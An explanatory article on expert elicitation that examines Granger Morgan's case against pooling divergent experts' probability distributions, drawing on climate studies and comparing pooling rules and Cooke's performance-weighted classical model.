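# Granger Morgan's case for reporting divergent experts separately

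## Expert elicitation and the climate studies by Morgan and Keith

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity or process in their field. The experts often answer with probability distributions, which show how likely they think each possible value is. Climate researchers, energy analysts and government agencies use the procedure when a decision has to be made before research can settle the matter. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer and policy analyst at Carnegie Mellon University, has published on expert elicitation since the late 1970s, first applying it to air pollution from coal-fired power plants and later mostly to climate change and energy technology.

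Experts who answer the same question often give very different probability distributions. A report can show every expert's distribution side by side or combine ("pool") them into one. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014), a set of lecture slides, Morgan says it is generally better to leave the judgements uncombined and use them to show the range of expert opinion. He adds that if the experts work from very different models of the science, the combined distribution may not adequately represent anyone's judgement.

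Morgan treats a probability as a statement of one person's belief, informed by all the evidence that person has. It must still obey the laws of probability, and it should approach the observed frequency when the same event has happened many times. There is no observed frequency for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, so two careful scientists can hold different probabilities without either having made a mistake. *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009), which Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues wrote for the US government's climate research programme, warns against imagining a "true" probability behind the experts' answers.

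### Drawing out one person's distribution

Morgan explains the method using the example of a colleague who has often driven to the airport in the middle of the day. The aim is a cumulative curve that gives, for each number of minutes, the probability that the drive takes that long or less. Before asking for any number, Morgan narrows the question by treating the time to reach the car and the time from the car to the gate as separate quantities, and by specifying normal traffic, with no major accident, ice storm or presidential motorcade.

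Morgan then asks for the longest time the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers that it once took 60 minutes and he missed his flight. When Morgan asks whether normal traffic could make it longer still, he raises his maximum to 65 minutes. He expects a challenge on the minimum, so he explains that the distance is 30 miles, everyone drives at about 60 miles an hour, and he sometimes goes a bit faster, which puts the minimum between 25 and 30 minutes. Morgan next asks for probabilities at chosen values between the minimum and maximum. The colleague gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive takes less than 60 minutes and 0.65 that it takes more than 40, so the curve passes through 0.98 at 60 minutes and 0.35 at 40. Morgan asks more questions of this sort and leaves the best estimate until last.

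This order guards against anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting number. People who give a best estimate first usually set the extremes too close to it. The colleague's answers suggest that this can matter a good deal, since he ended up assigning a probability of 0.63 to the range from 40 to 60 minutes, and his original maximum of 45 would probably have excluded much of that range.

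Morgan worries most about overconfidence, meaning distributions that are too narrow. One measure is the surprise index, the share of true values that fall outside the range a person regarded as almost certain, which should ideally be 2 per cent. Morgan summarises 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions in total, and finds people overconfident throughout. Scientists are overconfident too. He reproduces a history of measurements of the speed of light, drawn from work by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, in which the confidence intervals around the officially recommended value missed today's best measurement for more than two decades.

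Interviews with scientists follow the airport pattern but take much longer. As Morgan and colleagues describe the practice, when an expert gives a bound, the interviewer names a slightly more extreme value, or cites contrary evidence from the literature, and asks whether the expert can explain how such a value might arise. If so, the interviewer invites the expert to move the bound. Morgan and colleagues judge that this kind of challenge can work well against overconfidence, while the warm-up quizzes that some interviewers use to demonstrate the problem have little or no effect. Morgan also likes to bring a postdoctoral researcher who has just reviewed the literature and has no stake in the field yet. This second interviewer can mention that an answer seems to conflict with a research group's results. Sometimes the expert had forgotten those results. More often the expert knows them and discounts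 them, perhaps because of doubts about how the group calibrates its instrument, and the interviewers learn the reason for the disagreement as well as the expert's estimate.

Most of the preparation goes into wording the questions. Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, gives the example of asking for the price of gas in 2010, which sounds precise but doesn't specify regular or high octane, wholesale or retail, the country, or the time of year. He says that an interview takes several months to develop and test and several hours to conduct, and that attempts to speed things up almost always lead to shoddy results.

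### Whom to interview

Morgan looks for experts who together represent all of a field's major schools of thought, because he wants the range of responsible judgement rather than the representative sample a pollster would want. Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues, including Morgan and Keith, explain why in *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2007): "The route to scientific truth is not a matter of voting." An outlier may be correct, and experts who agree closely may all be wrong.

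Counts of experts therefore have limited meaning in these studies. If three specialists out of twelve give an event a high probability, a reader learns that serious people in the field hold that view, but not what share of the field does.

Morgan and his co-authors have mostly chosen panels using their own judgement and reading, though he notes that more formal methods exist. For the 2007 study they also took advice from colleagues, reviewed the draft list with a senior expert, and replaced two people who declined with others of similar background. One of the twelve, Stefan Rahmstorf, was a co-author who helped design the interview, though he answered before seeing anyone else's responses. A different team might have defined the mainstream differently, and in a panel of a dozen one extra dissenter visibly changes the results. Displaying the answers separately does not remove this dependence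 on who is chosen, but it lets a reader see how much of the spread comes from one or two people.

### Climate sensitivity in 1995

In *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, Morgan and Keith (1995) applied the method to sixteen leading US climate scientists, using the long interviews described above. Their best-known question was about climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global average temperature after a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. They asked for the change 200 years after the doubling. They also asked about the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, and about how each expert's distribution might shift after further research. David Keith also worked on each of the later climate studies below.

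The results appear as box plots on a common temperature scale, with one numbered row for each expert. A horizontal line covers the full range the expert considered possible, tick marks sit near the two ends of the distribution, and a box covers the middle half of the probability. Dots mark the mean and a central estimate. Readers can compare the rows to see which experts' distributions overlap.

Fifteen of the sixteen experts broadly agreed on climate sensitivity, and one disagreed with the rest. Their distributions for the pole-to-equator temperature difference were far more scattered, although it is closely related to climate sensitivity, and they disagreed even about whether the difference would grow or shrink. Morgan and colleagues point out that scientists had discussed climate sensitivity widely. Some of the agreement on it may reflect that discussion as much as independent assessments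 of the physics, though the two cannot be separated from the plots alone.

The page also has extra rows for answers that allow for a "surprise" or for a change of state in the climate system. Experts sometimes give much wider ranges when an interviewer tells them to include surprises, even though their ranges were already supposed to cover every possible value. A distribution that looks like an expert's final judgment can therefore depend on the interviewer's last prompt.

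Morgan found the same kind of disagreement outside physics. In a study published in 2001, he, Louis Pitelka and Elena Shevliakova interviewed forest ecologists about how a doubling of carbon dioxide would change the carbon held in trees and soils. The experts disagreed about whether several of these carbon stocks would rise or fall.

### Individual ranges and the consensus range

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body whose author teams review climate research and publish agreed assessments. Those teams often give a range for an uncertain quantity, and Morgan's later studies let readers compare that range with the ranges individual specialists give in private.

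Aerosols, the fine particles suspended in the air, supplied the clearest case. Most of them cool the planet, and researchers express the effect as radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. Morgan, Peter Adams and Keith interviewed 24 leading aerosol experts for a study published in 2006. Morgan and colleagues later compared the answers with the IPCC's 2007 assessment, which gave two separate aerosol estimates, each with a 90 per cent interval. To get a single range, Morgan and colleagues added the outer limits of the two intervals, which overstates the IPCC's uncertainty. Even so, 13 of the 24 experts gave a lower limit below the IPCC's, and 7 gave an upper limit above it.

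They conclude that the IPCC's range may be overconfident, although a group that has shared its evidence could reasonably end up more certain than its members were alone. Two considerations favour Morgan's reading. Individual experts already tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so a still narrower group range is suspect. The IPCC itself also warns its authors, in its guidance, that groups tend to converge on a value and then become overconfident in it. Research on group judgement similarly finds that members avoid conflict and that one or two people dominate without knowing more than the rest.

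The 2007 study examined the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Its collapse would cool the North Atlantic region by several degrees and raise the sea level there. Zickfeld and colleagues spent two years developing a 60-page interview protocol and tested it on a senior climate scientist. In the summer of 2004, they visited twelve experts and interviewed each for five to seven hours.

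All twelve experts expected the circulation to weaken as greenhouse gases increased, but they disagreed about how likely it was to collapse. Assuming the world would be 4°C warmer by 2100, eight gave a probability significantly different from zero that a collapse would be triggered, and three of those eight put it above 40 per cent. The other four thought the probability was negligible. Two experts considered a permanent collapse the most likely response if carbon dioxide quadrupled.

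The experts also disagreed about what drives the present circulation. At the start of each interview, they had sorted cards naming nine physical processes by their importance in driving it. Three ranked convective mixing, in which surface water grows dense and sinks, first or equal first, while another ranked it seventh. Morgan has used this kind of card-sorting in many of his studies, partly because it gets experts to separate what has a strong influence from what causes most of their uncertainty. Zickfeld and colleagues did combine some answers. They averaged some scores and computed an overall ranking where they thought it useful for the discussion, but they warned about the practice and printed the individual rankings alongside.

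In the last of the four studies, *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) interviewed 14 climate scientists about three scenarios in which radiative forcing stabilises at different levels. Even for a moderate increase in forcing by 2050, the experts' median estimates of warming since 2000 ranged from 0.8°C to 1.8°C, and for some pairs of experts the middle halves of their probability distributions did not overlap. Under the highest scenario, 13 of the 14 gave at least even odds that the climate system would undergo a basic change of state or become committed to one.

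The 2010 panel also answered the earlier question about climate sensitivity. The IPCC had described a range with an upper end of 4.5°C as "likely", which Zickfeld and colleagues interpreted as leaving a probability of about 0.17 for higher values. Ten of the fourteen experts gave values above 4.5°C a greater probability than 0.17.

In his 2015 talk *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan concludes that individual results can give a very different impression from a consensus statement, and he offers the Atlantic study as his best example. All twelve experts could have agreed only on something like "a collapse is possible but uncertain", which would hide the fact that some of them thought the risk negligible and others put it at about 50%. He advises the IPCC to elicit judgements from each member of an author team individually before the team begins work on its consensus.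 The IPCC would still report the agreed range, and readers could see how far the discussion had narrowed it.

A more basic doubt applies to all four studies. Millner and colleagues (2013), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, question the assumption that probabilities can express what an expert knows. Where the evidence is ambiguous, a scientist may have no single distribution in mind, but the interviewer's questions will produce one anyway. If so, even the separate box plots understate how unsure some experts were.

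### The 2014 review

By the early 2010s the method had become popular enough that some researchers were using it carelessly. Morgan had just published a study of the likely cost of small nuclear reactors in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The editor who handled it told him the journal was getting too many questionable elicitation papers and asked him for a commentary, which appeared as *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014).

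Much of the article concerns when not to run an elicitation. Morgan insists that elicitation is neither low-cost nor low-effort, though it may look like a cheap alternative to serious research. Analysts should draw on the best research available and turn to experts' judgement only if knowledge will still be inadequate when the decision is due.

Verbal answers are not enough either. In 1997 Morgan asked members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's science advisory board what probabilities they attached to words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by a factor of about 10,000, and the probabilities they gave for "likely" and "not likely" overlapped. A panel that agrees on the word "likely" may therefore disagree widely about the probability, so a consensus statement can conceal a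 split in this way too.

The most far-reaching caution is that some questions may have no experts, because people can know a great deal about a subject and still have little or no basis for predicting it. Morgan is comfortable with questions of fact that rest on empirical science and well-validated models. He is more doubtful the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave, and for such questions he wants analysts to ask first whether anyone has predictive skill. The interview technique does not guard against this problem, since a cooperative expert without such skill can still supply a maximum, a minimum and a smooth curve between them.

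## The argument against averaging, premise by premise

When experts still disagree after long and careful interviews, an analyst has to decide what to do with their distributions. David Keith addressed this question in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), an editorial in *Climatic Change* published a year after his climate sensitivity study with Morgan. He argued that an analyst who has difficulty combining opinions should take it as a warning and look for a different kind of policy analysis rather than a better formula. Morgan and colleagues gave similar practical advice in their 2009 report for the US government. Morgan returned to the subject in his 2014 review and in a published exchange in 2015.

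The case they make has five premises. They do not stand or fall together, and some are much stronger than others.

### Counting experts

Pollsters can estimate an election result from the share of randomly sampled voters who favour each candidate, because voters' opinions decide the result. Scientists' opinions do not decide how the climate behaves, so the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. Since an outlier may be correct, Morgan and colleagues think it is often best to explore what each expert's view implies.

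An equal-weight average turns the number of experts holding each view into a probability anyway. If one expert out of twelve is certain that an event will happen and the other eleven are certain it will not, the average is about 8 per cent. If the organisers had invited two more people from the outlier's school of thought, the average would have been 3 in 14, or about 21 per cent, with no change in the evidence.

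The average still gives the outlier 8 per cent, so the mere possibility that the outlier is right does not defeat averaging. It shows only that there is no special reason to choose 8 per cent. The premise is stronger when experts share evidence. Eleven experts who have read the same papers and use related models do not supply eleven independent pieces of evidence, so an analyst would have to know how far their judgements depend on one another before converting a head count into a probability. Morgan and colleagues say this dependence is hard to assess in practice, because experts usually know much, but not all, of the same research and judge its credibility differently even after discussing it.

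Separate reporting still weights the experts' views through the choice of panel, however, because a reader who sees eleven boxes on one side and one on the other will give more weight to the eleven. An analyst who averages can at least state the weights and let others change them.

Morgan and colleagues' partial answer is to run the analysis once for each school of thought. A school with nine members and a school with one then get one run each, but someone still has to decide what counts as a school. For analysts who want to weight individuals by expertise, the 2009 report recommends asking experts to rate their own expertise on each quantity, because asking them to rate one another can be contentious when opinions differ strongly.

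### An average that nobody believes

Two scientists who agree on how a system works may still disagree about the value of one coefficient, and a value halfway between theirs makes sense to both. If they disagree about how the system works, there may be no theory halfway between theirs, and the average of their distributions may describe a world that neither thinks possible. On this view, an analyst may therefore average parameters but not models.

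Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that policymaking commonly needs a single representation of an uncertain quantity. In a footnote, they allowed exceptions for an average that does not properly represent any expert's views and for judgements that feed a very non-linear model. Morgan (2015) replied in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple* that these exceptions deserved more than a footnote, and he illustrated the first with the study of the Atlantic overturning circulation.

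Invented figures that roughly resemble that study's results illustrate his worry. Suppose that four of twelve experts put the probability of a collapse at zero, five put it at 10 per cent and three at 50 per cent. The average is about 17 per cent, a figure no expert gave. A reader who saw only the average might think that experts are mildly worried, when a third of the panel sees no risk and a quarter sees even odds of a collapse.

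Yet 17 per cent could be a sensible belief for the reader to hold. Imagine a coin with the same face on both sides. One witness is sure that it has two heads, and another is sure that it has two tails. Someone who trusts them equally should give heads a probability of one half, although both witnesses would call that number absurd. The laws of probability require this kind of averaging from anyone who is unsure which model is right:

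P(event) = P(model 1) × P(event if model 1 is right) + P(model 2) × P(event if model 2 is right) + …

A pooled probability can therefore be a good guide for someone who cannot tell which experts to believe, even if it describes the experts' views poorly. It does damage when a report presents it as a description of those views.

Morgan accepts a version of this. In 2003 he wrote that an analyst who can list all the possible model forms can analyse each one separately and then combine the results. If the analyst cannot assign probabilities to the models, Morgan suggests at least putting bounds on the range of outcomes, and rough order-of-magnitude methods may provide bounds even when the list of models is incomplete. So he does not object to averaging over models as such, but the weights are hard to justify, and counting each model's adherents is a poor way to justify them.

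### Pooled inputs and non-linear models

Analysts often feed experts' distributions into another model, for example to turn a range of warming into a range of economic damage. In a non-linear model, equal steps in an input do not produce equal steps in the output. Morgan and colleagues say separate reporting matters especially when the judgements will go into such a model. In his slides, Morgan is firmer, saying that one should "definitely not" combine the distributions for this purpose.

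A simple example tests the rule. Expert A is sure that a quantity x equals 1, expert B is sure that it equals 3, and the model squares x. Separate runs give 1 for A and 9 for B. A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. With equal weights, it gives x = 1 and x = 3 a probability of one half each. Running the model on the whole pooled distribution gives 1 or 9 with equal probability, and a mean of 5. The two possible answers are the same as in the separate runs, so pooling has not distorted the results. The same holds for any model, however non-linear, because each part of the pooled distribution goes through the model just as it would in a separate run.

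If the analyst averages the values first, x is 2 and the output is 4, which neither expert expects. Replacing the two-humped pool with a smooth bell curve centred on 2 would be a similar mistake, because most of the probability would then sit where neither expert puts any.

A second kind of error can arise when the model has two inputs. Suppose it multiplies x by y, and A is sure that both equal 1 while B is sure that both equal 3. If the analyst pools x and y separately and treats them as independent, the computer will sometimes combine one expert's x with the other's y. The four equally likely outputs are then 1, 3, 3 and 9, even though neither expert expects an output of 3.

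| Treatment of the two experts | Possible outputs of x times y | Mean | Probability of an output above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs, or a linear pool of each expert's (x, y) pair | 1 or 9 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Each input pooled separately, then treated as independent | 1, 3, 3 or 9 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Values averaged before the run | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The means differ by the covariance of x and y across the experts, which is 1 here. Breaking up the pairs also halves the probability of a large output. The problem also affects a linear model that adds x and y, so non-linearity is not the only cause. Separate runs of that model give 2 or 6, while inputs pooled separately give 2, 4, 4 or 6. The mean is still right, but half of the probability falls on 4, an answer that neither expert accepts. The harm comes from averaging values or from breaking up each expert's joint view of the inputs.

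Morgan and colleagues still have a good reason for their rule, which is to let decision-makers see whether, and how much, the experts' differences matter to the overall decision. Separate runs are most informative in a non-linear model, where a small difference in an input can produce a very large difference in the output, for example by pushing an ocean current past the point of collapse. The rule also protects analysts who asked about each quantity separately and do not know how an expert's answers are related. The 2009 report suggests that such analysts run a model once with its key variables uncorrelated and once with them perfectly correlated. In the multiplication example, the first run gives 1, 3, 3 or 9 and the second gives 1 or 9. The rule is a sound working precaution, but it is too strong as a statement about every kind of pooling.

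Some evidence points the other way. In *Combining Experts*, Baker and Olaleye (2013) studied whether analysts who split a quantity into parts for elicitation should combine the experts' judgements before or after putting the parts back together. Combining early gave smaller errors with less variance. In their simulation the difference could be quite small on average, but with real data it could be significant for individual decisions. In a master's thesis, *Effects of Different Methods of Aggregation of Probabilities*, Olaleye (2013) adds that combining late causes a systematic error, although it sometimes does better by chance. Olaleye applied both methods to experts' judgements about solar power, nuclear power and carbon capture, used the results to choose a portfolio of research investments, and again found an advantage in combining early.

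This can fit with the multiplication problem. For example, if a technology has to clear two independent hurdles, each with a true probability of 0.5, its chance of success is 0.25. A habitual pessimist gives 0.3 for each hurdle and a habitual optimist gives 0.7. An analyst who averages the experts at each hurdle and then multiplies gets the correct answer, 0.25. An analyst who multiplies first gets 0.09 for the pessimist and 0.49 for the optimist, which average to 0.29, which is too high. Each expert's two estimates are linked by temperament, and averaging at each hurdle before multiplying removes that link.

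Suppose instead that the two experts hold rival theories, one of which is true, and that the analyst finds the theories equally plausible. Then the link is real, and 0.29 is the right probability. The best order therefore depends on why the experts differ. Morgan's interviewers have some chance of finding out, because they ask experts for their reasons.

### Disagreement as information

If an analyst runs a policy model once per expert, the results show whether the choice of expert changes the conclusion. Morgan was already doing this in *Technical Uncertainty in Quantitative Policy Analysis* (Morgan, Morris and colleagues, 1984), which studied sulphur pollution from coal-fired power plants. Sulphur leaves the chimney mainly as a gas. As the plume drifts downwind, some of the gas turns into fine sulphate particles and some of the sulphur falls to the ground. Atmospheric scientists can estimate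 how much is in each form after a given time in the air. Health scientists then have to judge how the pollution affects the people who breathe it.

Morgan and colleagues asked leading researchers in both fields for probability distributions. The atmospheric scientists' estimates of what happens to the sulphur in the plume varied little, but the health scientists' estimates of possible health impacts varied widely. For a hypothetical new plant in the Ohio River Valley, models elicited from seven leading health scientists predicted anything from a significant probability of no health effects to a small probability of effects on the order of 20 per cent of total mortality.

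A single pooled estimate of deaths would have merged these two very different situations. When the answers are reported separately, a government can see that more research on plume chemistry would do little to settle the question, while research on health effects might do a great deal. It can also see where pooling is harmless, because averaging the answers of atmospheric scientists who nearly agree loses almost nothing.

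Experts can disagree widely about a quantity and still support the same decision. Suppose a pollution control costs $100 million a year, and three experts value its benefits at nothing, $30 million and $400 million. The average is about $143 million, which exceeds the cost, but two of the three estimates are below it. Running the analysis separately for each expert shows that the decision depends on the third expert's estimate. If the control cost $500 million, all three estimates would lead to rejection despite the disagreement. Morgan and colleagues report from experience that apparently deep disagreements sometimes make little difference to the policy conclusion and are sometimes critical.

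The pattern of disagreement can be informative too. The 2009 report cites a survey by the economist William Nordhaus, published in 1994, in which social scientists and natural scientists gave systematically different estimates of the damage from climate change. An average of all the estimates would have depended on how many people from each group Nordhaus surveyed, and would have hidden the difference between the disciplines.

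Running every combination of experts separately multiplies the work. Five atmospheric scientists and seven health scientists make 35 combinations, and a third panel of six would bring the total to 210. Someone has to reduce that number, and the natural way is to pool the experts wherever their differences turn out not to matter. A linear pool can also preserve all the information if the analyst labels each expert's part of it. The strongest version of this premise is therefore an argument against publishing only the pooled result.

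One run per expert also assumes that each expert has a single probability distribution. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* tested this assumption in a betting experiment with 29 climate scientists. Each scientist gave a low, median and high value for climate sensitivity, then chose between $50 bets. A scientist might be indifferent between betting on red or blue when a ball is drawn from an urn with 50 of each, and also between betting that climate sensitivity lies above or below the median. Each bet then has a probability of one half, so a scientist with a single distribution should not care whether to bet on the urn or on the climate.

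Five of the 29 scientists made choices, at one or more points on their distributions, that no single set of probabilities could explain. Such choices were more common among scientists who also preferred known to unknown odds in a test unrelated to climate (3 of 9, compared with 2 of the other 20). Millner and colleagues take this as a sign that the scientists' knowledge of climate sensitivity was ambiguous, although with so few people the statistical support is modest (p = 0.083). They suggest that a range of probabilities may describe such beliefs better, which would mean several runs for some experts.

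### Who will use the answer

Keith's editorial is mainly about who the analysis is for. Keith complains that too much climate policy analysis prepares tools for a benevolent world dictator to do cost-benefit analysis. That reader would want an end-to-end calculation, from emissions through warming and damage to the best policy, which has to rely on the combined opinions of experts. But no such dictator exists, and climate policy comes from many governments with different interests and different exposure to the damage. Keith says the dictator framing encourages analysts to leave out this variety. Keith thinks more limited analyses give more robust results and depend less on combining experts' opinions.

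So pooling still has a narrow use, when a single decision-maker needs one calculation from beginning to end. A dam operator deciding how much water to release tonight is much closer to that position than a climate negotiator is.

In his reply to Bolger and Rowe, Morgan grants that decision-makers commonly want a single representation because it makes their lives simpler, but he denies that they need one. He recalls Senator Edmund Muskie's wish for a "one-handed scientist", who would never add "on the other hand". Morgan says policymakers should deal with disagreement and not "hide behind some mathematical procedure that masks important disagreements". Andy Stirling, who has studied science advice and taken part in it, argued similarly in *Nature* in 2010 that experts should resist pressure to present one definitive interpretation, so that decision-makers remain accountable for their decisions.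 Pooling bears on that accountability because an analyst who picks the weights has made part of the decision.

The case for giving people one distribution starts with the reason for consulting several experts. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis*, describe it as simply the desire to obtain as much information as possible. Someone who has to act now must then use all that information to make one choice. A city building a sea wall, for example, must pick one height even if it has consulted twelve experts who disagree. That height will make sense under some weightings of the experts and not under others, even if nobody wrote the weights down. Readers shown separate curves may also average them by eye, in a way no one can check.

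When meaningful prediction is impossible, Morgan and colleagues also suggest looking for policies that work reasonably well across a wide range of possible futures. This helps when such a policy exists, but it does not avoid weighting altogether, because a planner who leaves an extreme view out of the range gives it a weight of zero.

Often, though, a decision-maker can manage without exact weights. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, so it pays on average if the probability of the loss is above 10 per cent. Expert A puts that probability at zero and expert B at 50 per cent. The precaution is then worth buying if B's view deserves a weight of more than one fifth, so the decision-maker has to judge only whether B is that credible. An equal-weight pool would give 25 per cent and the same recommendation, but would not show how far the weights could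 move before the recommendation changed.

### How strong the claim is

In his slides, Morgan advises against combining experts only "in general". The 2009 report calls separate reporting generally better if the experts disagree significantly. Morgan and colleagues say that the choice of weights and method makes little difference to the result when the experts' distributions overlap a good deal, but that it is "often" best not to combine opinions at all when some barely overlap, as with strongly differing schools of thought. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* also discusses both when combining makes sense and when it does not. Morgan says "definitely not" only about inputs to a non-linear model, and even there the arithmetic supports a narrower warning, since a linear pool that keeps each expert's answers together does no harm.

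## How judgements are combined, and the evidence for doing so

The case for pooling is that an average is provably more accurate than the typical expert in it, and that an analyst can test a pooled forecast against known answers, which isn't possible with the impression a reader forms from twelve box plots. But how well pooling works depends on the rule, and the common rules can give very different answers.

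### Three pooling rules

To write the linear pool as a formula, suppose the experts give an event the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and have weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. Then:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The geometric mean of odds starts from each expert's odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10 per cent gives odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. With equal weights, the analyst multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

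pooled odds O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p) for each expert

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result. The median is simpler still. It is the middle answer, or the point halfway between the middle two when the number of answers is even.

| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
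| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% | 5.05% |
| Four at 0%, five at 10%, three at 50% | 16.7% | 0% | 10% |

When the lower of two answers drops from 1 to 0.1 per cent, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about two thirds. In the last row, which shows the invented panel on the Atlantic circulation from the previous section, four experts answer exactly zero, so the geometric mean is zero whatever the other eight answer. The median would stay at 10 per cent even if the three most worried experts raised their answers from 50 to 99 per cent.

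Clemen and Winkler conclude that no single way of combining experts' judgements is best in all circumstances. The choice depends much on why the experts differ. If one of them has the right theory and the analyst cannot tell which, the laws of probability lead to the linear pool. If they all have the same evidence and each makes some random error in judging its strength, averaging the logarithms of their odds tends to cancel the errors.

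An analyst combining whole distributions can average the experts' probabilities at each value, which is called the linear pool, or average their values at each probability. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 per cent sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their values gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps neither. The linear pool gives a range of about 0 to 11. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) use this example in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* and call averaging the values a common and rather severe mistake.

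### Why averaging reduces error

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast as the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one expert says 10 per cent and another says 90. Whether or not the event happens, one of them scores 0.81 and the other 0.01, an average of 0.41. Their mean forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 in either case.

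The gain of 0.16 is exactly the variance of the two forecasts, and the same relation holds for any panel:

average of the experts' scores = score of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

A variance cannot be negative, so the average forecast never scores worse than the experts do on average, and its advantage grows as the experts disagree more. This holds regardless of who is right or whether the experts are independent.

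The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If the event happens, the expert who said 90 per cent scores much better than the average forecast. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so someone who knew nothing could have done as well. The guarantee also compares the average only with an expert picked at random, and Morgan doesn't advise anyone to pick that way. It is still a reason not to choose a favourite from twelve separate curves without good grounds.

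Adding experts to a panel improves the average less when their errors are correlated. If twelve experts make independent errors of similar size, with no common bias, averaging their estimates cuts the expected squared error by 92 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the cut is 46 per cent, and adding more experts with the same correlation could not raise it above 50 per cent. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that simulations and experiments favour panels of 5 to 12 for equal-weight averages. Smaller panels are sensitive to outliers, and beyond 12 each new member adds very little.

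### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on expert judgement at Delft University of Technology, thinks analysts should test experts before averaging their judgements. In 1988 he and two colleagues proposed a method that he calls the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrate it with a study of the Great Lakes, in which Rothlisberger and colleagues asked nine experts how much fishing, wildlife watching and water use there would be if ships had never brought invasive species in through the St Lawrence Seaway.

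Nobody can observe the Great Lakes without the invasive species, so the experts answered 13 test questions along with the 41 questions of interest. The test questions asked for figures that government agencies published later, such as the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006 and the number of days people spent fishing for sport. For each question, the experts gave a median and a range they judged 90 per cent likely to contain the true value. Test questions must come from the expert's own field, because experts are no better than other people at almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and their scores on those do not predict how well they do in their field.

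The first score measures statistical accuracy. An expert who answers ten test questions should expect about one true value to fall outside the 90 per cent ranges. If the expert's probabilities were sound, the chance of three or more falling outside would be 0.07, of four or more 0.01, and of five or more 0.002. The actual score is a similar probability that also takes into account how the true values fall on either side of the medians.

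An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the second score measures informativeness. A range of 5 to 10 per cent for the share of a population exposed to a hazard is more informative than a range of 3 to 90 per cent. The analyst multiplies the two scores. Informativeness scores usually vary between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores vary by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges cannot make up for frequent misses.

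The analyst then chooses the accuracy cut-off that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score. Experts below it get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their combined scores. The analyst uses these performance weights in an ordinary linear pool. In a common variant, the weights change from question to question, so an expert who is unusually vague about one quantity gets less weight on that question.

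In the Great Lakes study, performance weighting gave seven of the nine experts no weight and the other two about 35 and 65 per cent. The expert with the larger share had given the least informative answers to the questions of interest. The expert with the most informative answers had the worst accuracy score, about two in a billion. An equal-weight pool scored 0.04 for accuracy and the performance-weighted pool 0.93. Even so, the two pools gave similar medians for the impact of the invaders. They differed mainly in their ranges, which were 34 per cent wider on average in the equal-weight pool.

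### How well the weights perform

Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and March 2015. Of about 320 experts, only 87 scored above 0.05 for accuracy, the usual threshold for statistical tests. About a third scored below 0.0001. These were established specialists answering questions from their own fields, so the overconfidence Morgan worries about is common.

Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 31 of the 33 studies. Most of that advantage may come from narrower ranges, since performance weights were more informative in 32 studies but more accurate in only 26. Equal weights were more accurate than the experts' own scores might suggest, and their lowest accuracy in any study was 0.04. This is because a linear pool of overconfident experts who disagree has a much wider range than any one expert gives. Averaging the experts' values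 instead of their probabilities doesn't widen the range in this way, and its accuracy was below 0.05 in 18 studies.

Weights chosen using a set of questions will naturally do well on those same questions, so the fairer test is to set the weights on some questions and score the pool on the rest. On this test, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the collection to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. The average accuracy score on the held-out questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where perfect accuracy would average 0.5. Performance weights therefore gave narrower ranges but were slightly less accurate.

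Cooke and colleagues found, using 570 answers, that the median of the experts' pooled distributions was typically a better best guess than the average of their medians. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from the median of an equal-weight pool, and 1.65 times the error from the median of a performance-weighted pool. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were quite close to the correct answer, 200.

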